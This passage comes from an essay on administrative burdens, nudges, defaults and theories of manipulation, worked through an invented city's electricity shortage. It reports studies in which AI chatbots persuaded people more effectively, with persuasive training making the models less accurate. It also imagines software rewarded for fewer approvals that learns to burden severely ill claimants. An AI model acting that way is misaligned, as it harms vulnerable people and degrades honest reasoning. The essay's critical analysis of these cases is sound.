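The closures hurt people with little education and moderately severe conditions the most. Longer journeys seem to have mattered less than crowding at the offices that stayed open. The queues ended up selecting people, and doing it badly, though nobody had designed them for that purpose.

Two studies of SNAP examined the effect of removing a burden. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran a randomised trial in Pennsylvania with just over 30,000 people aged 60 or more who had not enrolled in SNAP. All were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so they probably qualified. One group received nothing. A second received a letter saying that they probably qualified, with a number to call, and a later reminder. A third received almost the same letter, but with the number of a charity whose staff filled in the form with them and helped with the documents. Nine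 months later, 6 per cent of the first group had enrolled, 11 per cent of the second and 18 per cent of the third.

About three in ten people called in each of the two groups that got letters, so the promise of help did not draw more calls. But among callers, 60 per cent applied when the charity helped them and 31 per cent when it did not. The letter alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled, and the letter with help cost about $60. An average year of benefits was worth about $1,500.

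The people who enrolled because of a letter were less needy than those who enrolled without one. They qualified for smaller payments, had been less ill and were more likely to be white and to speak English as their first language. This comparison supports Nichols and Zeckhauser, since the paperwork had been keeping out people with less to gain. But the 70 per cent who never called looked needier on all those measures than the people who did. Most of them did not enrol, and the experiment does not show whether they rejected the offer or never opened the envelope.

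Kleinman (2026), in *Transaction Costs and the Take-up of Social Safety Net Programs*, studied 18 states that simplified SNAP enrolment between 1995 and 2010 for older people who already received Supplemental Security Income, a cash benefit for people with very little money. Nearly all of these people qualified for SNAP automatically, yet only about 40 per cent had it. All 18 states dropped the interview. Some posted a short form, some let people enrol while they applied for the cash benefit, and a few posted a payment card that became active when first used to buy food.

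Kleinman compared states that adopted the change with states that did not, rather than running a randomised trial. The study also compared single people with couples, since most of the adopting states covered single people but not couples. Enrolment rose by 8 to 13 percentage points. Enrolment in Medicaid and in help with heating bills did not rise at the same time, which makes it less likely that a wider trend explains the result.

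In states that posted the cards, enrolment rose by about 15 percentage points, from 45 to 60 per cent. That was about twice the effect of posting forms, though those states may have differed in other ways. Even with no form to fill in, about 40 per cent did not take part. Distance to a shop that accepted the cards seems to be one reason. Across the states that used automatic or joint enrolment, the gain was much smaller where such shops were hard to reach.

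### Why the findings on targeting conflict

These studies all find that burdens reduce claims, but they differ on whose claims fall, partly because they measure need differently. Alatas and colleagues surveyed what households consumed. Deshpande and Li counted people who met the official test of disability. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used medical records and the size of the benefit, while Kleinman used characteristics such as age and education to predict who was likely to go short of food. A frail pensioner with a modest income may count as needy on one of these measures but not on another.

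The studies also differed in whose burden they changed. Introducing an application requirement in Indonesia affected whole villages, including many households with almost no chance of getting the money. The letters in Pennsylvania affected only people willing to phone. Closing an office takes help away from people who cannot manage the form alone, and they are unlikely to be the ones who respond to a letter with a phone number.

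The two SNAP studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. People receive a payment card without having to call anyone, so the card might reach some of the needier people whom the letters missed. Kleinman found a somewhat larger effect among people more likely to go short of food, but the differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

The same inconvenience can also have opposite effects on who joins a programme and who stays on it. In 2007 Indiana hired IBM to run its welfare system, and IBM introduced websites and call centres in place of meetings with local caseworkers. Glitches and long waits followed, and the state stopped the rollout in 2009, after about two-thirds of its counties had converted. Wu and Meyer (2023), whose study Finkelstein summarises, found that the new system discouraged less needy people from joining but pushed out needier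 people who were already receiving benefits and had to prove again that they qualified.

Requiring people to apply for benefits and making the application harder can have different effects on who receives them. Rafkin, Solomon and Soltas (2024), as described by Finkelstein, found that people receiving American benefits consume considerably less than people on similar incomes who do not receive them. Having to apply may therefore favour poorer people overall, even if an extra form or a closed office excludes people in greater need. There is some evidence for requiring an application, but hardly any that a harder application selects better.

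### What an hour costs

Eyal, Romain and Robertson defend rationing through inconvenience only under certain conditions, and call for research to establish when those conditions hold. They assume that a health system has to ration somehow. If so, an inconvenience should be compared with other ways of rationing, such as outright refusal, rather than with giving everyone what they ask for.

Imposing a burden can be better than refusing outright. If a hospital refuses a scan to everyone with ordinary back pain, it also refuses the patient whose pain is the first sign of something rare, but she can still get one if it only makes everyone wait two weeks or come back for a second appointment. This helps only if people who need the scan are better able to persist than people who don't, and serious illness often makes persisting harder. An operator therefore has to find out whether this condition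 holds for each group of claimants before using it to defend a burden.

In *Rationing with Time*, the philosopher Julie Rose (2021) argues that demands on people's time burden them unequally, even though time can seem fairer than money because everyone has 24 hours in a day. People differ in how much time they have left after work, care and sleep, and in how freely they can choose when to use it.

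Wages are a poor measure of how much a wait burdens someone. A consultant who earns $100 an hour can work while she waits on hold, but a carer who earns $15 may have to find somebody to sit with her mother, and may lose the shift as well. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of their paper, Alatas and fellow economists acknowledge that time spent applying costs the rich more money but may reduce the well-being of the poor more.

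An operator could meet part of this objection by keeping its phone lines open in the evening, accepting forms by post and letting a relative or nurse apply on a person's behalf. The form would be no shorter, but people could complete it when they can most easily spare the time.

### Too heavy to be a nudge

A nudge must leave every option easy to take, and a burden that screens people in the way Nichols and Zeckhauser describe cannot. If a household values the benefit at 10 and the burden of filling in a form at 1, it is still 9 better off applying. A household that thinks it over will stay away only if the burden is greater than the value of the benefit.

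Even tiny burdens can deter people. According to Finkelstein, Shepard and Wagner (2025) found that one extra step in enrolling for health insurance cut enrolment by 33 per cent. Those who dropped out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. A step that small could still count as a nudge, but not a helpful one. A person who misses out on insurance because of it probably put the step off or did not notice it, rather than deciding that the insurance was not worth the effort, so her absence reveals very little about her need.

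So an operator cannot easily claim both that its form takes too little effort to matter and that it takes enough effort to identify the people who really need help. Both claims can be true only where most people have very little to gain from applying, as with the better-off Indonesian households that were almost certain to fail the asset test.

Whether a burden is "cheap" should also be judged by its effect on the people who find the form hardest. When a form takes five hours on average, a retired accountant may need one hour while a stroke patient cannot finish without help. A burden is certainly too heavy to be a nudge if someone who qualifies and knows what the benefit is worth would still sensibly give up. It is also too heavy if she cannot complete the form alone and nobody offers to help.

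### A form for 2,000 medical households

Suppose the invented city exempts households with medical needs from its 1.08-kilowatt cap, but the exemption form is six pages long, needs a doctor's signature and takes three weeks to process.

If the 2,000 households responded like the older people in Pennsylvania, about 290 would apply after receiving a letter, and about 480 if someone also helped them by phone. People who depend on ventilators would probably be more likely to apply, because they have more at stake than people missing out on food assistance, but they may also be much less able to. The Pennsylvania figures therefore can't predict how many households in the city would apply, but they show how little an operator can infer from the number of forms it gets back.

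Exempting these homes takes only about 2 watts from each of the others, so the form is pointless as a way to ration electricity. The only good reason to require it is to stop false claims.

False claims would do little damage at first. Suppose the operator replaced the form with a single box to tick, and 10,000 ordinary households ticked it dishonestly. The cap for everyone else would have to fall by about 16 watts, which few people would notice. If half the city claimed an exemption, the cap for the other half would fall to 0.96 kilowatts, and each of those homes would lose twice as much as under an equal cap. By then the operator would clearly need to check claims, but it could start with the box alone and add checks if claims rose far above 2,000.

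A small burden might be enough here, as it was in Indonesia. The exemption gives an ordinary household 120 watts for one evening. A short form with a signed declaration, and a chance of inspection later, would probably put off most people who want to run a tumble dryer. Requiring a doctor's appointment as well would deter few more of them, and it would be much harder for a housebound patient to manage.

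The three-week wait matters more than the six pages. If the shortage is tonight, a decision in three weeks amounts to a refusal. The operator could exempt people as soon as they apply and check their claims afterwards. A patient could die because of a delay, whereas a false claim would take only a tiny amount of power from the other households for three weeks.

Better still, the city could ask hospitals and equipment suppliers to register patients who agree, much as Pennsylvania used its Medicaid records to find people who probably qualified for SNAP. The meter would then apply the exemption by default, without anyone having to travel to a shop. Records would still miss a second-hand machine or a patient who moved in last week, so the city would have to keep a short form and a telephone line.

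Renewal rules need the same care. It would be perverse for a city to re-enrol people automatically, as under the Texas thermostat terms, while making ventilator patients prove every June that they are still ill.

### When software sets a different burden for each person

A paper form is the same length for everyone, though some people find it harder to complete than others. But software can show one applicant two questions and another twenty, or send one to a human adviser and another to a chatbot.

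There is good evidence that administrative systems burden some people more than others, but not that they do so to single people out deliberately. In another study that Finkelstein describes, Homonoff and Somerville (2021) looked at SNAP recipients who had to attend an interview to keep their benefits. The office assigned the interview dates at random. People with later dates had less time to rearrange a missed interview, and more of them lost their benefits. Those who lost benefits because of a later date were at least as needy as the average recipient. Among all the cases that failed to renew, about three-quarters were soon back on the programme.

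Indiana shows that a badly automated system can burden people on a large scale. In Pennsylvania and the states that mailed payment cards, officials instead used existing records to identify people who probably qualified and made it easier for them to claim. None of these states used software to predict how much trouble each person would tolerate and set the burden accordingly.

Such a system is possible and could, in theory, be benign. It could skip questions whose answers are in the city's records, or offer a call to somebody who has been stuck on the same page for ten minutes. It might also try to give each claimant the burden that separates the needy from the rest, but Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument applies to an office that cannot see who is needy. Software that can reliably identify who needs an exemption could grant it, so making the claimant fill in a form would be a waste. If the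 software cannot identify who needs one, it has no reliable way to set the right burden either.

Software may well be able to predict who will give up. Suppose the operator rewards its system for approving fewer exemptions. An extra page is much harder for the severely ill claimant from the earlier example than for the healthy one, so adding it to her form is the most effective way to prevent an approval. A system that tries different forms and keeps whichever produces the fewest approvals could learn to burden her most without any record of her illness. It would only need to detect that people who type slowly, or return to the form several times, often abandon it.

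Her neighbours would find this hard to notice, because their own forms were short. The operator would record few refusals, and its approval rate might even rise, because the people who struggled had dropped out before anyone could refuse them. Deshpande and Li could detect the damage from office closures because they knew when each office had closed and could compare approvals with applications across areas. When forms vary from person to person, there may be no shared date or place to compare.

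To make such a comparison possible, the operator could record which version of the form each person saw and where they stopped, and give a random sample of applicants the shortest version. It could also phone some of the people who gave up to find out whether they qualified. If many of them had a ventilator at home, the city would know that its form was rationing electricity and withholding it from people who needed it.

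## How strongly can an automated system steer behaviour without force?

An extra page on a form can stop a sick person from claiming. A reworded message or a different thermostat setting requires much less effort from people, so it may also have much less effect on what they do. The operator of the invented city needs to know how large that effect is, because if steering cannot close the city's 12-megawatt gap, the operator will have to cap supply or cut people off.

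### Ordinary nudges

The usual starting point is *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into an average. It drew on 447 results from 212 publications, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations. If that held for electricity, a typical nudged household would use less than about two-thirds of households that were not nudged would.

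Mertens et al. also found what they judged to be moderate publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found an effect, and journals are more likely to print it. When a nudge has a small real effect, most small studies will miss it, and those that detect it will mostly have overestimated it by chance. The average effect across published studies is then too high.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data by averaging several statistical models of publication bias. The estimated effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.11.

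The paper's title overstates its results. Taken together, the results fit "no effect" and "some effect" about equally well, and the most precise results favour some effect by about three to one. The evidence is strongly against any average effect from giving people information. It is inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, with a best estimate of 0.12 and a range from zero to 0.43. Effects also vary so much between studies that some nudges may work well even where the average is close to zero.

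Two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services, kept the results of every trial they ran, which reduces the problem of publication bias. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. Most of the units' trials tested letters or emails encouraging a single action, such as bringing a neglected house up to code. Nudges raised the share of people taking the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the units' trials, where the share rose from about 17 per cent to just under 19.

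Small samples explain much of why academic trials report larger average effects than nudge-unit trials. The typical academic trial gave a nudge to 484 people, and the typical nudge-unit trial to about 10,000. According to DellaVigna and Linos, the smaller trials could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more. If the real effect is 1.4 points, a trial of that size has to overestimate it about threefold for the result to be statistically significant. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, since academics more often approached people in person or changed how a choice was laid out.

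The 1.4-point figure is a better guide to what a public body can expect from a letter. It does not cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left out the one trial that changed a default.

*Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022) argues that all such averages combine results nobody can sensibly compare. An electricity operator would indeed learn little about thermostats from an average of studies on fruit displays and pension letters. But larger syntheses also find that effects shrink after correction. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, which covered incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06, with wide variation around it. If the true effects followed a bell curve with the reported spread, about three in ten would go in the wrong direction.

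### When a utility changed the default

The most useful experiment for the invented city took place in Sacramento, California, between 2011 and 2013. The local utility wanted households to use less electricity on hot afternoons, so it offered them a new price plan. *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior* (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020) analyses the results. The plan charged 75 cents a kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 p.m. on twelve days each summer, which the utility announced at least a day ahead. The standard price was 9 to 18 cents, depending on how much electricity a household had already used that month. At all other times, the new plan was slightly cheaper.

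The utility randomly chose some households to invite and others to enrol automatically unless they objected. A control group heard nothing and stayed on the standard price.

| | Invited to join | Enrolled by default |
|---|---|---|
| On the plan at the start | About 20% | 96% |
| Average cut per enrolled household, in a peak hour | 0.66 kWh | 0.33 kWh |
| Average cut across everyone in the group, in a peak hour | 0.13 kWh | 0.31 kWh |

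Enrolling people by default halved the average response of those on the plan, but it more than doubled the total saving. The utility had expected only about half of the default group to stay, but 89 per cent were still on the plan by the end of the second summer, not counting people who had moved house.

A little over 70 per cent of households were passive: they would not have joined if invited but did not leave when enrolled. Nobody can identify these households individually, but their average response can be calculated because the utility formed the groups at random and passive households were on the plan in only one of them. Dividing the difference in average use between the groups by the passive share gives a cut of about 0.24 kilowatt-hours per passive household in a peak hour. This assumes that households that would have joined if invited save the same amount whether they sign up or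 are enrolled. If signing up makes people try harder, the true figure for passive households is higher.

Whether a household stood to gain or lose money had almost no bearing on whether it took part, so passive households did not stay because the plan suited them. Of those that opted out, 48 per cent would have paid less on the new plan even without changing their habits. The effort of leaving cannot explain much either, because a phone call, text or email was enough. Fowlie and colleagues conclude that most people were not paying attention, and that this was reasonable because the plan would have changed the monthly bill by less than $10 for 96 per cent of households. The operator of a similar scheme should therefore not take a 96 per cent enrolment rate as evidence that 96 per cent of households approve of it.

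The default saved electricity only by putting people on a plan with higher peak prices, which led them to use less. On a special day, three kilowatt-hours of air conditioning cost $2.25 instead of at most 53 cents. The trial therefore combined a nudge with an ordinary financial incentive. A thermostat preset, by contrast, saves power without anyone responding to it, as long as nobody changes it back.

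In the second summer, savings grew among the passive households and shrank among those that had chosen to join. Some people seem to have noticed the plan only when a large bill arrived. People whose bills rose by a fifth or more in the first summer cut their use by more in the second.

### Eleven megawatts out of twelve

Suppose the invented city follows the Sacramento pattern. When the operator invites its 100,000 households to use the thermostat preset, 20,000 volunteer and save 0.2 kilowatts each, or 4 megawatts in total. If the operator makes the preset the default, another 70,000 less attentive households stay on it. They save only 0.1 kilowatts each, because they set it up badly or somebody turns the thermostat down halfway through, but together they add 7 megawatts. The remaining 10,000 households opt out. The total is 11 megawatts, which is 1 megawatt less than the city needs.

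These savings are invented and cautious. The default group in Sacramento cut its peak use by about 12 per cent, which would be enough for the city, but those households faced a price of 75 cents. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the less attentive households saved 0.12 kilowatts each, the city would save 12.4 megawatts, which is enough, but at 0.08 kilowatts each it would fall 2.4 megawatts short. An operator cannot know beforehand how much these households will save, but it can calculate fairly exactly what a cap on each meter will save.

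Rewriting the invitation would achieve much less than changing the default. If a better letter persuaded another 1.4 per cent of households to volunteer, the average effect in the nudge units' trials, the city would gain 1,400 households and 0.28 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts from changing the default.

The operator is still one megawatt short and will have to disconnect about 900 homes unless it finds further savings. It could pay the 20,000 volunteers to save another 50 watts each, or go back to the 10,000 households that opted out, which would cover the shortfall at 100 watts each. The second option may look cheaper to the operator, but these are the only households that have clearly refused.

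### A system that keeps trying

A single letter treats everyone alike and stops when they have read it. *Adaptive steering* is nudging that a system personalises and keeps adjusting from data on how people respond. In the invented city it might work like this:

1. **Profile.** The software collects what the operator knows about a household, such as its hourly electricity use, how often it has overridden a preset and which messages it has opened.
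2. **Predict.** It estimates how likely the household is to accept tonight's preset after each possible message.
3. **Choose.** It sends the message with the best prospects, perhaps a comparison with the neighbours, at the time when the household usually looks at the app.
4. **Observe.** Within minutes the meter shows whether electricity use has fallen.
5. **Update.** If it hasn't, the software lowers its estimate for that message and tries another. If it had sent the message to ten similar households before and five had complied, one more refusal would lower the estimate from 50 to about 45 per cent.

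Yeung calls this a "hypernudge". She contrasts it with a speed hump, which slows down ambulances as well as reckless drivers and stays the same whatever they do. In her account, the system adjusts the choices it offers a person in response to what that person has just done and to trends across the whole population. The data also go back to the operator, who can store them and reuse them for other purposes. For example, an operator might later use a record of who overrides a thermostat on hot evenings to help decide who gets a place on another programme.

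She thinks such guidance can be powerful because of how the systems work and how many people each can reach. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, but Facebook can reach millions of users at once.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, replies that a hypernudge is a system of ordinary nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, not a new and stronger type of nudge. Personalisation alone does not make a hypernudge. In an American project to help school pupils apply for student aid, a script checked how far each pupil had got with the form and sent a text message to match. The messages were personal, but they changed only occasionally and the software was very simple. Google Maps differs because it responds within seconds and uses traffic data as well as the driver's position.

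If Mills is right, an adaptive system is made of parts that are usually weak when tested separately, so its strength must come from choosing better among them or repeating them. He argues for repetition by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. Once a driver has ignored the hump and driven on, it no longer affects her, but Google Maps keeps giving her instructions until she switches it off.

The effect of even a weak prompt might add up with repetition. Suppose each message persuades 5 per cent of the people who are still refusing. Ten messages would then persuade about 40 per cent of those who had refused at the start. In the city, that would be 4,000 of the 10,000 households that opted out, saving 0.4 megawatts. This estimate is on the high side, because the people easiest to persuade would give in first and later messages would work less well on the rest. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026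 review, also reports that the effect of a nudge depends on whether it favours something the person already wanted, and people who have opted out have shown that they do not want the preset.

Mills adds that people have to work harder to avoid such a system, and that they may not understand it even if the operator explains it. A resident could learn that three factors determine which message she gets and still not know how her neighbours' behaviour affects one of them. She also becomes an experimental subject, because the software can improve only by trying things on people. A driver can switch off Google Maps, but few households can do without their electricity supplier, so the operator of a public system would have to let people stop the messages without giving up the service.

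An operator needs many households to learn which message works best. If about 17 per cent of people respond anyway, reliably detecting that one message works 1.4 percentage points better than another takes roughly 12,000 households for each. A city of 100,000 households could therefore compare about eight messages in one evening, provided that it treated all residents alike. It would probably have too few households to test messages separately on small groups, such as pensioners in top-floor flats. The software can act before the evidence is conclusive, but it will then often switch messages because of chance differences in response. Commercial platforms can observe their users many times a day, whereas the city's operator learns only on evenings when power is short, and there may be ten of those in a summer.

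### Targeting people who claim unemployment benefit

A trial in New Mexico provides some direct evidence on prediction in public administration. People who claim unemployment benefit there have to state online each week whether they did any work, and the state reduces that week's payment if they earned something. In a trial covering 9,833 claimants over three weeks in August and September 2016, the unemployment office tested messages meant to get more of them to declare their earnings.

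The office randomly assigned claimants to see either no message or one of several. The message appeared in a box on the screen if the claimant answered that they had not worked. Some messages stated that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported their earnings accurately. Others described the harm to other unemployed people, the state's checks or the penalties for fraud, and one type was just a reminder. An algorithm also gave every claimant a weekly risk score from 1 to 100, using facts such as their last job and how they behaved on the site.

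Across all claimants, the messages raised the share who declared work by half a percentage point, from about 4.4 per cent, but this rise could easily have been due to chance. Among claimants with scores above 80, the share doubled from 3.5 to 7.1 per cent, which an office that looked only at the average would have missed. Lower-risk claimants showed no reliable change. Within the high-risk group, every type of message except the reminder seemed to work, though the comparison between types was exploratory.

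The office showed the messages to people at every level of risk, and the researchers used the score to find out where the messages had made a difference, so targeting did not make them any stronger. If the office had shown them only to high-risk claimants, those claimants would presumably have declared just as much. The benefit would have been sparing thousands of other people a warning about fraud.

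The system was also only partly adaptive. The risk score changed from week to week, but each claimant saw the same message every time, so the system did not learn which message suited whom. The office also audited too few claims to tell how many of the extra declarations were true. High-risk claimants who saw a message declared only about $23,000 in extra earnings over the three weeks, or about $4 per message shown. The researchers estimate that this could amount to $400,000 a year if people do not get used to the messages and start dismissing them.

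The invented city could use prediction in the same way. If its software could identify the households most likely to leave a high setting unchanged in an empty house, the operator could message only them. But, as with the forms, software that looked for the people least likely to object might well pick out people who are ill.

### Chatbots that argue back

A system built on a language model could write a new message for each person and answer their objections. The largest experiments on this kind of persuasion have concerned politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on about 77,000 people and more than 700 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person mattered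 less. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

In the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without changing what they do.

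These results make it hard to argue that software can only nudge people weakly. They also suggest that the profile at the start of the adaptive loop may matter less than Yeung's account implies, at least when the system can hold a conversation. But neither set of experiments tested a public body dealing with people who depend on it. Someone who is short of money and needs an answer about her benefits may defer to an official chatbot more than a volunteer would, or she may distrust it or have no patience for a debate. Giving money is also a single act, whereas someone sitting in a warm room for three hours has time to change her mind. An operator would therefore have to test for itself how many households would keep a preset because a chatbot had persuaded them. Evidence that such persuasion works would not settle whether it is manipulative.

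### Small effects on many households

The most relevant figures for messages about energy come from *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action on climate change*. Giving people information changed their behaviour by about 0.05 standard deviations, and comparing them with other people changed it by about 0.08. Asking people to set goals or make commitments seemed to work three times as well as comparison, but mostly in studies of volunteers, so it would probably have a smaller effect across the whole city.

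An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is tiny for one household. If the standard deviation of peak use in the invented city is 0.6 kilowatts, a message comparing each home with its neighbours would save about 48 watts per home. Over three hours at Sacramento's standard prices, that is worth less than three cents, too little to notice on a bill. Across 100,000 households, the saving is 4.8 megawatts, which is two-fifths of the gap and enough to supply 4,000 homes. Results from other trials may not apply to one evening's peak.

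A resident who says the messages make no difference to her may therefore be right, even if the operator is using them to shift several megawatts of demand.

Risks also add up across homes. Suppose, as another invented figure, that the preset caused one serious illness for every 10,000 enrolled homes. No household would notice the danger, but with 90,000 homes enrolled, the city should expect nine serious illnesses. The Sacramento trial cannot be used to estimate such a risk because the utility excluded households on its medical assistance programmes. If the 2,000 medical homes in the invented city behaved like everyone else, about 1,400 would be on the preset only because nobody there had paid attention to it.

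## When does steering become manipulation?

The strength of an influence does not show whether it is manipulation, since an honest appeal can work very well and a lie can fail. The working definition of manipulation here is influence that misleads people or uses their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. It is close to one that the philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978, one of many in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). This definition handles obvious cases but leaves unclear what counts as a weakness, or whether leaving a thermostat alone is one. According to the revised entry, philosophers still do not agree on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

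Suppose the operator in the invented city wants households to accept a thermostat preset, three degrees warmer than usual, from six to nine this evening. It could go about this in five ways.

- The accurate warning: a message explains that the city is 12 megawatts short, that the operator may have to cut off as many as 10,000 homes, and that the preset would help.
- The disclosed default: the operator turns the preset on, and a notice on the thermostat explains the change, the reason for it and how to undo it with one tap.
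- The exaggerated warning: a message claims that the whole city will go dark unless the household accepts, which the operator knows to be false.
- The timed message: the wording is that of the accurate warning, but software sends it when each person is likely to be most tired, because tired people refuse less often.
- The slow button: the preset is already on. "Keep" works at once, but "opt out" shows a spinning circle for 40 seconds, although there is nothing to load.

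### Sorting nudges by reflection and transparency

*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen, 2013) sorts nudges by whether they make people think or act on automatic behaviour, and by whether people could reasonably work out their purpose and how they operate. These distinctions would sort the city's messages roughly as follows.

| | People can work out its purpose and method | They probably cannot |
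|---|---|---|
| Works through reflection | Accurate warning | Exaggerated warning, timed message |
| Works on automatic behaviour | Disclosed default | Slow button |

Hansen and Jespersen worry mainly about the right-hand column. Their scheme is useful because critics of nudging often conflate bypassing people's deliberation with deceiving them. A default can work through inertia even when people are told how it works, and a false message can make people think hard.

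A method's place in the table can change with what the person being steered knows. The disclosed default moves to the right if the notice about the preset is in an email that nobody opens. The slow button moves to the left for a resident who has tried to cancel a gym membership online and guesses that the delay is meant to discourage them.

### Influence that bypasses or subverts reason

Many philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reason. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, thinks this is the most popular account. An influence bypasses reason if it works without engaging a person's judgment, as subliminal advertising would if it were as powerful as people imagine. It subverts reason if it engages their judgment but impairs it, for example by giving them more figures than they can take in.

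Cohen finds counterexamples to both halves. Bypassing reason is not enough for manipulation, because someone who dresses smartly for a job interview hopes to make an impression that no argument supports, yet hardly anyone would call him a manipulator.

An example from the philosopher Moti Gorin shows that someone can manipulate a person without subverting their reason. Jacques believes in God and thinks he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find, counting on him to reason properly about them. Jacques does so, accepts the arguments and kills himself, as James had hoped.

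The legal scholar Sunstein (2025) gives a broader definition in *Defining Manipulation*: influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. On this view, James arguably manipulated his cousin, because he exploited his cousin's powers of reflection. But the definition depends heavily on what "respect" means. In one of the puzzle cases that open Sunstein's *Manipulation*, a city's utilities must supply clean energy by default, though customers can opt out to save money. A customer who never reads the letter has not deliberated about the choice, but it isn't obvious that anyone has disrespected her ability to do so.

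In *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges give people reasons, because they work through mental processes that respond to evidence. For instance, people tend to treat a default as a recommendation, and it can be sensible to follow a recommendation from somebody who knows more. Levy therefore denies that nudges generally bypass people's reason.

Levy's argument supports the disclosed default, provided the recommendation is honest. Without a notice, a resident might think the operator chose the preset temperature to suit her home, when the operator chose it to suit the grid. The notice corrects that impression. The argument doesn't support the slow button, because a spinning circle is no evidence that she would be better off in a warmer room. At most, it falsely suggests that the system is busy.

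Every thermostat needs some factory setting, but that alone does not excuse the choice of a particular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is on a packed subway train to a job interview. He cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The operator is likewise responsible for choosing the setting that saves it the most power.

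### Influence that leads people into mistakes

Robert Noggle's theory, as Cohen describes it, is that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief should be true, for example, and fear should be in proportion to the danger.

This explains why an appeal to emotion can be fair. The accurate warning may frighten a resident, but a blackout in a heatwave is frightening, and some fear may help her take it seriously. The exaggerated warning makes her more afraid than the facts justify. Noggle's test is whether the person exerting influence is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position as a decision-maker.

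The timed message would fail that test if it got tired people to agree to something they would reject when rested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that a manipulator can wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. He drew on psychological research into "ego depletion", the idea that willpower runs out with use, though later replications have cast doubt on how strong the effect is.

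Cohen's example of the shrewd beggar is awkward for Noggle, and it closely resembles the timed message. The beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father would not have stopped for him in the street a minute earlier, but he gives now because his hand is already in his pocket, his children are watching and the chocolates look extravagant beside the beggar's need. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him, yet the father has made no mistake, because he gives to charity often and wants his children to put the needy first. A resident who cares about preventing blackouts, but would have been too busy at noon to act, may be in the same position when she gets the message while sitting on the sofa.

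A defender of Noggle could adopt a stricter standard, on which being swayed by momentary circumstances is itself a mistake. Noggle says something similar about a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level: he thinks customers make a mistake when they respond to something as unimportant as position. Cohen replies that it is sensible to take the salad in front of you when you have little time for lunch. The same is true of a resident who leaves a preset alone because a slightly warmer evening is not worth thinking about, and a standard that counts her behaviour as a mistake would also count most everyday decisions as mistakes.

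Noggle also applies the theory to pressure, which he argues is manipulative when it exploits someone's tendency to overreact to a small cost or reward, against her own better judgment. Suppose a resident values her time at $15 an hour, so waiting 40 seconds for the slow button costs her about 17 cents. If three cooler hours are worth $2 to her, giving up is a mistake that the operator has profited from. But if they are worth 10 cents, she is right to give up, and on Noggle's account nobody has manipulated her.

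Cohen objects that it can be right to give in to manipulative pressure. A couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want to take. The other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The reluctant parent sensibly decides that going is better than disappointing them. Nobody has made a mistake or believed anything false, but one parent has manipulated the other.

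### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, make secrecy the central feature of manipulation. In their view, manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by exploiting her vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become so. People who discover the influence afterwards feel played.

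Under this theory, the timed message is clearly manipulative, because a resident can check every word of it and still not know why it arrived when it did. Susser and colleagues give a similar example. They think a doctor who advertises his contact details on a health website is probably not manipulating anyone, but they would condemn a psychiatrist whose advertisements reached only people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when those people probably felt worst.

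The theory also sets a high standard for disclosure. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are the target of manipulation does not neutralise it, because they also need to know who is doing it, how and why. In a full notice for the disclosed default, the electricity operator would explain that it raised the temperature to save power and that it used a default because most people leave defaults alone, though it might not want to disclose the second reason.

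Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are the main difficulty for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. He hides neither his method nor his aim. Similarly, if the operator of an allocation system sent someone a message every hour that read, "You are one of the few people still refusing to help," the pressure would be obvious, but most people would still call it manipulative.

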